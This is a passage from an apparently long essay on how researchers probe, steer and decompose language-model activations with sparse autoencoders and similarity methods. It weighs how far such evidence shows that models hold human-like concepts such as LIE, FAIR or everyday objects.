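The penalty strongly influences the result. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Three units of (1, 0) plus four of (0, 1) rebuild it exactly, and so do five units of (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is lower for the single direction, because its total is 5 rather than 7. If the three directions stood for HOSTILE, FALSE and LIE, the SAE would encode the activation as LIE rather than as HOSTILE and FALSE, even though both fit it equally well.

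*Steering* changes the activation and leaves the researcher to watch what happens. She picks a direction $\mathbf{s}$, usually one that another tool has found, and adds some multiple of it while the model is generating text:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \lambda\mathbf{s}$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. When someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model named the Golden Gate Bridge.

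### Why decoding is weak evidence

Researchers *decode* a concept when they recover its labels from activations, usually with a probe. Geometry alone can guarantee high accuracy. If there are no more than $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, and they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), then a flat boundary can separate the two classes however the points are labelled. Such a boundary exists if some $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ make $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i+b$ equal +1 for each lie and −1 for each honest statement. This condition gives one linear equation per statement and $d+1$ unknowns, namely the $d$ entries of $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. There is always a solution when the points are in general position and there are no more equations than unknowns.

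If three points in a plane don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate them by label no matter how someone assigns two labels to them. With four points, this isn't always possible. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so a researcher could label 8,193 statements by flipping a coin and some linear probe would still separate the two labels perfectly. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that even with twice as many points, half of all labellings are separable.

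*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with 500 positive and 500 negative activations per set from Llama 2-7B-Chat. For some behaviours, the two groups overlapped heavily along the difference of their means. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups given their spread, completely separated the groups even in one such set. But each activation has 4,096 numbers, so some direction would probably have separated the same 1,000 points if Braun had shuffled the labels.

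The obvious remedy is to test the probe on *held-out* statements, which it never saw in training. A probe that has only memorised labels assigned by coin flip will score about 50% on these. But if the held-out lies come from the same collection as the training lies, they will share its accidental features. If the lies in that collection happen to be hostile, a probe that detects hostility will still pass. The test is harder when the held-out cases are of a different kind. Ying and colleagues' truth probes, for example, failed on the pretend liar's statements.

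*Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same every time the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. To test a probe for lying, a researcher could randomly label each speaker's name "liar" or "not liar". If the probe detects real lies with 95% accuracy but also learns the random labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is five percentage points, and its success is weak evidence about the model.

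A selective probe may still have found the wrong thing. *Matched contrast sets* address this by holding everything fixed except what matters. In Ana's case, a researcher could keep her statement that the train leaves at 11:15 and vary only what she believes and when the train really leaves:

| | Train leaves at 10:40 | Train leaves at 11:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana believes 10:40 | ordinary lie | Ana's case |
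| Ana believes 11:15 | honest mistake | honest and true |

Suppose the researcher trains a probe on ordinary lies and honest truths, then tests it on Ana's statement and the honest mistake. A probe that tracks belief will group Ana's statement with the lies and the honest mistake with the honest truths. A probe that tracks falsity will do the reverse. Neither pattern matches the falsity view. On that view, neither case is a lie, because each meets only one of the two conditions for lying.

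A linear probe may be unable to give that answer. Suppose that believing a statement false shifts the activation by $\mathbf{u}$, that the statement actually being false shifts it by $\mathbf{v}$, and that the two shifts add. If the boundary is halfway between the ordinary lie and the honest truth, Ana's case scores $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})/2$ relative to the boundary, and the honest mistake scores the negative of that. Unless both sit on the boundary, the probe will classify one of them as a lie. The falsity view would therefore fail this test even if every English speaker held it. On both views, honest mistakes aren't lies, so the researcher could add them to the training data as non-lies. But if the two shifts are at right angles, the boundary with the widest margin then depends only on belief, and the probe still classifies Ana's statement as a lie.

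The falsity view only has a fair chance if the model responds to the combination of the two conditions as well as to each of them. The researcher can check this by computing

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{lie}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{Ana}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{mistake}}+\mathbf{a}_{\text{truth}}$$

which is zero if the shifts merely add. If it is zero, a probe's verdict on Ana comes mostly from the design of the test, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

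### What it takes to represent something

A probe that passes every test shows that the activations carry information about lying. In the technical sense, one variable carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. If half of all statements are lies, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given statement is a lie. If a pattern occurs in 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements, knowing whether it is present reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the pattern carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the statement is a lie.

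Correlation is a weak test of representation, because almost everything is correlated with something. Machine-learning researchers tend to call any internal state a representation, but philosophers usually require more. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to exploit the information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the information about the streets to navigate but doesn't use the information about the ink, so the map represents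 only the streets. If she could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it wouldn't represent the streets either, because she couldn't exploit its information about them.

Jacqueline Harding made a similar proposal in 2023, which also requires that a representation can be *wrong*. If a pattern represented whatever produced it, it could never be wrong, and it would be odd to say that it represented lies in particular. Suppose a model processes the story of an honest mistake, the supposed LIE pattern appears, and the model advises the colleague never to trust Ana again. It is natural to say that the model misrepresented the mistake as a lie. If the pattern appeared just as strongly for every false statement, and the model's advice also depended on whether the statement was false, it would be better to say that the pattern represents falsity and was correct.

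On Yetman's account, a system can use a representation and still fail. A traveller who holds a map upside down will consistently go the wrong way, but she is still using the map. This matters for value concepts because a model could represent fairness and use that representation to write convincing excuses for unfair treatment.

Different tools test different parts of these accounts. A difference of means or a probe, with the right controls, can show that a pattern carries information. So can an SAE feature, if it is checked against independently labelled cases and not only the texts that activate it most. Steering, erasing the pattern, or copying it in from another text tests whether the model uses it. Evidence of misrepresentation requires both a probe to find cases where the pattern doesn't match the facts and an intervention to show that the model's errors follow the pattern. For example,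 a researcher could copy the LIE pattern into a story about an honest speaker and see whether the model then predicts that the speaker will apologise, or that the colleague will check the timetable next time. People draw these inferences from LIE, so they are better evidence than whether the model produces the word "liar".

Sometimes the evidence is how a model's activation patterns are arranged relative to one another. Language models arrange colour words in a way that modestly but significantly resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match amounts to representation only if the model uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. Matches are easy to find, so one may be a coincidence. A match may also be an artefact if the activations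 match one structure only because they match another that resembles it. Both worries apply to values. If a model's arrangement of CRUEL, UNFAIR and DISLOYAL resembles people's, this may be because both resemble the pattern of which words occur together, and the model may use only that pattern.

### What steering can't show

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is among the best-supported examples of a feature that represents something. Beckmann and Queloz list three tests that it passed. It was *sensitive*, since it responded to the bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. Sensitivity alone would also fit a feature for bridges or famous landmarks, but this feature was also *specific*, since its strongest activations came only from the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also *causally effective*, as the steering showed.

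Steering alone would have shown much less, because any direction that overlaps with what the model uses will steer it, whatever else the direction contains. Suppose a model's answer depends only on the first of the two numbers in its activation. Adding either (1, 2) or (1, −2) raises that number by one, so both change the answer by the same amount, even though the two directions have a cosine of −0.6 and point in largely opposite ways.

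Braun's experiments suggest that this happens in practice. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun computed steering directions from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples, or the answer already filled in. Cosine similarities between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86. These directions can't all be the model's own direction for the behaviour, and because they steered about equally well on average, their success gives no reason to pick one. A researcher who had tried only one kind of prompt could easily have missed this, because with the standard prompt, 150 pairs of examples were enough to produce nearly the same direction each time for most behaviours.

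Steering also made the intended answer less likely for about a third of test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. It worked best where the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way, and where the two groups were well separated along the difference of means. Researchers can therefore check whether the individual differences agree. If they don't, the average probably summarises several things, and it would be a mistake to call it the model's concept.

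### Why SAEs disagree with one another

SAEs seem to avoid the main weakness of probes because nobody tells them what to look for, but their features can still be unreliable evidence of what a model has learned. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from, and the SAEs learned different features. If a LIE feature appears in one run and not in the next, it is hard to say that the model has it. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a 2025 study of features that are mere statistical artefacts, in which Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to language models that had random weights and had learned nothing, and still found features that looked interpretable. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so some of what an SAE finds may come from the input text rather than from anything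 the model has learned.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic explanation. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the most common ones first. Larger SAEs should then keep the features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method, the overlap was at most 15%.

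A match means a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 46 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but two matching directions can still differ on difficult cases. The theory also explains why small SAEs produce odd mixtures. One feature in a small SAE responded both to mathematical transformations and to a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, from the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had separate features for these. A small SAE might also have one feature for fair shares and funfairs. But the guarantee covers only common features, and lies that happen to be true are very rare in text, so it may not cover a feature for them.

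Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, think the problem is looking for directions at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that days of the week, temperatures, years and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces, which they call *manifolds*. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the curve. SAEs cut these curves into overlapping pieces. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A curve can be cut up in many equally good ways, which would explain why SAEs disagree between runs. The curved shape would also explain why steering with one feature can fail, since steering pushes the activation in a straight line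 off the curve.

If Peng and colleagues are right, researchers should train larger SAEs, and if Bhalla and colleagues are right, they should look for groups of features that together cover a curve. Each explanation could be right about different concepts. Value concepts often come in degrees, as harm ranges from a scratch to a death, so models could plausibly represent them as curves. An SAE might then have one feature for minor injuries and another for atrocities, but none for HARM as a whole.

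Comparing groups of features can also mislead. Bolik and colleagues looked at all the features active for a noun and then added adjectives, which typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should have stayed active, with some for "yellow" added. The model may not have lost the information, since many of the missing features had been active at earlier layers and most were now close to zero rather than strongly suppressed. But if adding "yellow" can switch off features for "shovel", counting the features that "lie" shares with "white lie" is a poor way to tell whether a white lie is a lie. This overlap was also almost uncorrelated with how typical people find members of a category.

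The relation between general and specific concepts is also unreliable, at least in image models. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE and found that only one produced many features below the second level of a hierarchy. When a specific feature such as "tennis racket" was strongly active, the general feature "tennis" tended to be weaker or absent, although a racket is good evidence of tennis. If this also happens in language models, a WRONG feature might be inactive in a story about betrayal because a BETRAYAL feature is active instead. Its absence wouldn't show that the model treats betrayal as acceptable. Forcing a hierarchy on the SAE during training didn't help much, because the features then followed the required pattern but the "specific" ones were often no more specific than the "general"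 ones. One learned hierarchy put swimming pools and billiard tables together under "pool", presumably because the image model had learned from captions. That grouping reflects an English word rather than a concept people have.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts no one thought to look for, whereas a probe requires a researcher to think of the concept first and collect labelled examples. Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They recovered manifolds they already knew about, such as temperature and political bias, and found one they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

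Instability matters less for this purpose. A feature that appears in only one run out of five can still suggest a concept for researchers to test with contrast sets, interventions and human judgments. Suppose an SAE had a feature that was active both for stories like Ana's and for stories about a burglar who breaks into an empty house, or a poisoner who uses sugar by mistake. This would suggest that people class her statement as a *failed attempt*, which it is on the falsity view, and would be a good reason to ask people whether they see the resemblance. The absence of such a feature would be much weaker evidence that people don't class it this way, because the SAE may have divided the activations differently.

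### The same word in different contexts

All four tools look for something fixed, such as a direction or a dictionary item. But a word's activation depends on its context, and Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how it changes. They gave 23 base models about a thousand words in a neutral prompt that only asked the model to think of the concept, and again in prompts about, for example, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they calculated a shift by subtracting the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under the other prompt.

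Context shifted different concepts in different directions, so a single correction would not fully undo its effect. The most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the shifts. Shifts for abstract words differed more from the average than shifts for concrete words, so a direction found for JUSTICE in one kind of text is probably less reliable elsewhere than one found for CHAIR. A steering direction averages out these differences, even though they are partly systematic.

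The relations between words were much more consistent from model to model. Most pairs of models largely agreed on which words lie close to which, and they agreed far less when the researchers scrambled the contexts. The shifts also followed a shared pattern, so knowing which words move alike in one model helped to predict how a new word would move in another. Hu and colleagues conclude that a concept is flexible because context moves it and stable because its relations to other concepts persist. Their measurements only partly support the claim about stability, because they compare different models in the same context. Two models could agree in every context even if the relations changed from one context to the next.

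Even so, the result gives researchers a reason to compare relations between concepts rather than single directions. The direction for UNFAIR in one model can't be compared directly with the direction in another, because the two models' activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. People have no activation space to compare it with. But researchers can ask both a model and a person whether UNFAIR is closer to CRUEL or to DISHONEST.

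## How closely model concepts match human ones

The third premise is that the structure inside models resembles that of human concepts. Ordinary object concepts such as DOG and HAMMER are a good test because psychologists have collected millions of human judgments about them. If models' representations of these concepts did not match human ones, there would be little reason to trust their representations of FAIR or HARM.

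### Comparing similarities

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems that have no axes in common, such as a model and a person or a brain. Researchers choose some items, work out how different each pair of items is in each system, and correlate the two lists of differences. Suppose a person rates how different an apple, a pear and a hammer are, from 0 to 10. A model with only two numbers per activation has APPLE at (0, 0), PEAR at (0, 3) and HAMMER at (4, 0), and the distances between these points give its list:

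| | Person's rating | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| apple and pear | 1 | 3 |
| apple and hammer | 9 | 4 |
| pear and hammer | 8 | 5 |

The ratings average 6 and the distances average 4. Subtracting the averages leaves (−5, 3, 2) and (−1, 0, 1), so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{(-5)(-1) + 3\times 0 + 2\times 1}{\sqrt{38}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{7}{8.72} \approx 0.80$$

The two fruits are the closest pair in both lists, but the lists differ on which fruit is further from the hammer. Many researchers correlate the rank order of the pairs instead, which gives 0.5 here. Three pairs are too few to conclude anything from, but 1,854 objects have about 1.7 million pairs.

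A related method, *Procrustes analysis*, rotates, shifts and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures how much variation the two sets share.

### Odd one out

Psychologists often collect similarity judgments by showing people three objects and asking which is least like the other two. Given a dog, a chicken and a fork, most people would probably pick the fork, but someone thinking about dinner might pick the dog. Researchers can also compute a choice from a network's activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* multiplies the activations of each pair entry by entry and sums the results. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining object is the odd one out.

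The largest human dataset of this kind covers the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. More than 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices online, covering about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected the same number of choices from each of two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the people had, while ChatGPT-3.5 received short descriptions of the objects.

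The researchers then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list for object $i$, the probability that objects $i$ and $j$ form the most similar pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

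Suppose there are three dimensions, which turn out to track being an animal, being connected with food and being made of metal. If the dog is (1.5, 0, 0), the chicken (1, 1, 0) and the fork (0, 0.5, 1), the probability of being the odd one out is 0.63 for the fork, 0.23 for the dog and 0.14 for the chicken. The fitting procedure allows no negative numbers and pushes most of the rest towards zero, which makes the dimensions easier to name.

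Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier researchers had found 66 in the human data, so the equal number isn't evidence of a match. The content of the dimensions is better evidence. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the human dimensions, which include "animal-related", "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related". Of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. This is a lenient standard, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. But dimensions that the researchers derived from random representations made no sense, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce sensible dimensions by itself.

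People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, which the models lacked. The models divided some categories more finely than people did. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini merged the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one for insects. This is a small warning for value concepts, because a model could match people's choices about cockroaches without separating what something is from how people react to it.

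Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. When they used RSA, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they fitted separate weights for each point in the brain, the figures rose to about 90% and nearly 100%. Fitting makes a close match easier to achieve because it can amplify the dimensions that help and suppress the rest.

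These results describe only the models' choices, because neither company lets outsiders read the models' activations. Du and colleagues could examine both in Llama 3.1, and found that similarities based on its choices correlated only 0.55 with similarities based on its activations. Both matched human similarities about equally well (0.51 and 0.49). A model's choices can therefore resemble people's without its activations having the same structure, at least at the layer the researchers examined.

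### Inferring a concept from its description

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* read activations directly, using a *reverse dictionary* task. The prompt lists several descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, then ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and an arrow. The activation from which the model predicts the next word, "moon", serves as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat", and different descriptions of the same thing should produce the same representation.

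The researchers used base models, mainly Llama 3 70B. Given descriptions of the THINGS objects, Llama 3 70B predicted the exact word for 80% of them after one example and 89% after 24. To check whether the model was simply copying, the researchers put the test description among the examples, paired with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

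Similarities between the concepts also became stable as the prompt included more examples. Their correlation with the similarities under a 120-example prompt was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. This is a comparison of different contexts in the same model, whereas Hu and colleagues compared different models in the same context. But every prompt was a list of definitions, so the result doesn't show that HAMMER keeps the same similarities to other concepts when the text is about a murder.

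The model's representations matched human judgments much more closely than static word vectors did. On the 52 pairings of category and feature that Grand and colleagues used, such as animals and danger, their median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.47 for static vectors. They also correlated 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for static vectors. On the human odd-one-out choices, they predicted 52% correctly. Guessing would get 33%, and differences between people limit any method to about 68%, so the model got a little over halfway from guessing to that limit. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

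In brain scans of three people looking at objects, the representations predicted activity across much of the visual system, and predicted it better than static vectors did. Dimensions from human odd-one-out choices explained more of the activity than the representations did in the early visual areas, which process simple features of an image. The researchers acknowledge that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text. On Yetman's account, it is therefore unclear whether they represent anything for the model, even though they carry a lot of information about human judgments.

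### Counting shared neurons

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used a technique from research on steering, where it identifies which neurons (single units in the network) to change. For each concept, they collected 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, and tested how well each neuron's activation separated the two groups. Neurons that separated them well enough counted as *experts* on the concept. The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share, divided by the number of neurons that are experts on at least one of them. If DOG has ten experts, CAT has eight and they share six, their similarity is 6/12 = 0.5.

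The researchers compared these overlaps with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. In Pythia, a family of open models, the correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model they tested and 0.79 for the largest. Agreement between humans was 0.84. A later version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* reports that alignment matches the level between humans. The correlation for activations on single words was at most 0.25.

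They also found signs of a hierarchy. Of the experts that DOG, CAT, HORSE and CHEETAH had in common, 42% were also experts on ANIMAL, compared with 0.6% and 8% for their two baselines. This looks more like a human hierarchy than what Grandien and colleagues found with SAEs in image models.

Part of the match may arise because certain words appear together in the test sentences. Another language model wrote those sentences, and a sentence about cats often mentions dogs too, so a neuron that responds to "dog" could count as an expert on CAT. If people also rate things that go together as similar, the overlaps would match their ratings even if the model did not separately represent what makes two animals alike. Sentences about cats that never mention other animals would be a better test.

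### Does the structure hold across tasks?

If a person has one concept of a crocodile, it should show up whether she lists its features, compares it with other things or rates it on a scale. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. Belgian students had listed features in Dutch years earlier. Eighteen Americans made choices between triplets, and ten rated every pair from 1 to 7. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of the 30 concepts and used Procrustes analysis to compare the maps:

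| Tasks compared | Variation shared in humans | Variation shared in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | less than half |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | less than half |

Suresh and colleagues concluded that people use a common core of concepts in all three tasks and that the models may not. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to study human concepts, because a researcher who tries only one task might report a conceptual structure that results from another task would contradict.

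But the mix of pairs inflates the human figures. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine an animal with a tool, so any two methods that separate animals from tools will largely agree. Most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from its ratings. Its feature lists agreed with its triplet choices as well as people's triplet choices agreed with their ratings. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale.

Work on newer models supports this second explanation. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* also asked models to rate pairs and found the similarities for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 very close to people's, though not identical. Many open models with only 8 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) did better than GPT-3.5. That removes the most obvious cause of GPT-3's incoherence. A proper retest, however, would give a current model all three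 tasks.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with people, using 128 THINGS objects. The study used only triplets, so it didn't retest coherence, but it did examine what makes a model more human-like. Models post-trained to follow instructions matched people better, and this was the strongest predictor. Larger models also matched people better, but size had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for other differences between models. GPT-5.4, which they added as a probable upper limit, matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests.

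A base model may do badly on triplets because it doesn't treat the prompt as an instruction, so better results after post-training don't show that post-training gives a model human concepts. The reverse-dictionary study got good results from base models by reading their activations. Studdiford and colleagues' data also fit this explanation, since how closely models matched people correlated 0.68 with the models' scores on an instruction-following test. Their main findings also held for 213 emotion words, which are closer to value concepts than objects like banjos and cars are.

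Doubts about coherence remain. The abstract of the 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to having concepts.

### Compression and typical examples

A model that sorts things into the right categories may still arrange them differently from people within each category. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues examined this as a trade-off. Calling a robin, a sparrow and a penguin all "bird" saves information but loses what distinguishes them. They scored each way of grouping a set of words, with lower scores being better. The score rises with the information needed to say which group a word is in and with how spread out the words in each group are.

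The models' groups matched human categories well above chance. But the distance between a word and its category name only weakly matched people's judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Bolik and colleagues found a similar result with SAE features. The models' groups also scored as more efficient than people's, which Shani and colleagues took to show that models compress aggressively while people keep detail that is useful in varied situations.

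The typicality result is more convincing than the cost comparison. Human categories have no coordinates, so researchers have to measure their spread in a model's space. An algorithm that looks for tight groups in that space will tend to find tighter ones than the categories people formed to cook, hunt or talk to one another. Typicality also matters more for conceptual analysis, because a model that classifies lies well but doesn't capture typicality couldn't show whether Ana's statement is an atypical lie.

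### What text leaves out

Several of these studies found the weakest match for colour and texture. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this systematically with about 4,442 words. They had models answer questions that people had already answered, such as how exciting a flower is and how much one experiences it by smell or through actions of the torso. The questions used 18 scales: seven that didn't ask about particular senses or movements, six for senses and five for parts of the body.

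For each scale, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well the people agreed with one another. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. On the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, 16 of the 28 comparisons showed no sign that the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. Those six were all from GPT-4, whose training included images.

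GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely connected with vision, and how close that connection was accounted for 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. The figure for Gemini and PaLM was 26%. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement. In Studdiford and colleagues' study, models trained on images had no advantage, but those models were given only words, whereas Gemini was given the same photographs as the people in Du and colleagues' study. Training on images may help mainly when the question is about how things look.

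These results suggest that the grounding objection is right about some parts of a concept and much weaker for others. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated 0.90 with people's on *valence* (how good or bad something is), one of the scales that didn't involve the senses. This is encouraging for value concepts, though rating whether "flower" is a pleasant word is much easier than deciding whether a wage is fair. The human ratings are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Xu and colleagues got similar results with other sets of human ratings, but those are public too.

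### People differ too

No model can match everyone if people disagree. Suppose 70% of people pick the fork as the odd one out, 20% the dog and 10% the chicken. A model that always predicts the fork will be right 70% of the time, and no model that knows only the three objects can do better. Researchers call this limit the *noise ceiling*. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives a ceiling of 66.7% for THINGS triplets and reports that an image model trained on the human choices reached 61.7%. So the 52% from the reverse-dictionary study is well below what a model can achieve by learning from human choices.

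A model can also agree with people better than they agree with one another, as all four of Xu and colleagues' models did on valence. A model can do this without understanding valence better than people do, because it only has to reproduce what their ratings have in common. Suppose each person's ratings are the sum of a shared part and an independent personal part, with equal variance. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.5, while a model that reproduced only the shared part would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each person. A model trained on many people's writing may well come close to that shared part.

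That makes models more useful for studying shared concepts than personal ones. It also makes it hard for a model to show how much people differ. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* found that models had difficulty reproducing the variation between individuals. If seven in ten people call Ana's statement a lie, a model that always labels it a lie matches the majority but doesn't show that three in ten disagree.

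The noise ceiling has a weakness of its own, because it doesn't separate people who have different concepts from people who answer carelessly or change their minds. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tried to measure personal differences more directly. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts in their own words: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. A language model trained to compare sentences turned each definition into a vector. For each concept, they then analysed the difference $\delta_{ij}$ between the definitions of every two people, $i$ and $j$:

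$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha + a_i + a_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average difference, $a_i$ is how much further person $i$ tends to be from everyone else, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. *Sharedness* is $1-\alpha$, and *idiosyncrasy* is the proportion of the variation in $\delta_{ij}$ that comes from $a_i$ and $a_j$.

Sharedness ranged from 0.79 for plant to 0.85 for jacket, but even comparing people's definitions of a rose with their definitions of a jacket would give about 0.67 on the same scale. Idiosyncrasy was between 65% and 73%, which Durstewitz and Buehler take as support for the idea that people have stable personal concepts. These percentages mean that the variation comes mostly from some people's definitions being far from everybody else's, not that two-thirds of a concept is personal. Each person wrote only one definition per concept, so a single odd sentence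 would produce this pattern even if the writer would have defined the concept normally the next day.

In their other test, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of a concept, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for PLANT. The program predicted that they would choose the description closer to their own definition, and it was right 63.0% of the time. When it used another participant's definition instead, it was right 60.6% of the time. This small difference was statistically reliable, so the definitions do contain something personal, but most of their predictive power came from what participants had in common.

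This is fairly encouraging for studying shared concepts of everyday things, at least in this young and mostly student sample. People probably vary more in what they count as fair than in what they count as a jacket. Researchers should therefore measure how much people agree on a value concept before deciding whether a model matches it well.

### What a match in similarities leaves open

Two systems can agree on every similarity and still sort cases differently. For example, an honest truth, Ana's statement and an ordinary lie might sit at 0, 6 and 10 on a line. Someone who counts everything above 5 as a lie would say Ana lied, while someone who draws the boundary at 8 would say she didn't. The distances between the cases are 6, 4 and 10 for both people, so RSA would show a perfect match. A model that matched those distances would therefore give no evidence about which boundary people use,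 and the likelihood ratio for whether LIE requires falsity would be 1.

Similarity is evidence about a concept, but it also leaves out much of what people use the concept for, such as drawing inferences. A child and a biologist may both say that a whale looks more like a shark than like a cow, but only the biologist will infer that it breathes air and feeds its young on milk.

This limitation is less serious when researchers compare concepts in many respects. The reverse-dictionary representations reproduced ratings of danger, size and speed, as well as overall similarity. A model that matched people on hundreds of such ratings could still draw some boundaries between concepts differently, but in fewer ways.

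### Why do models resemble one another?

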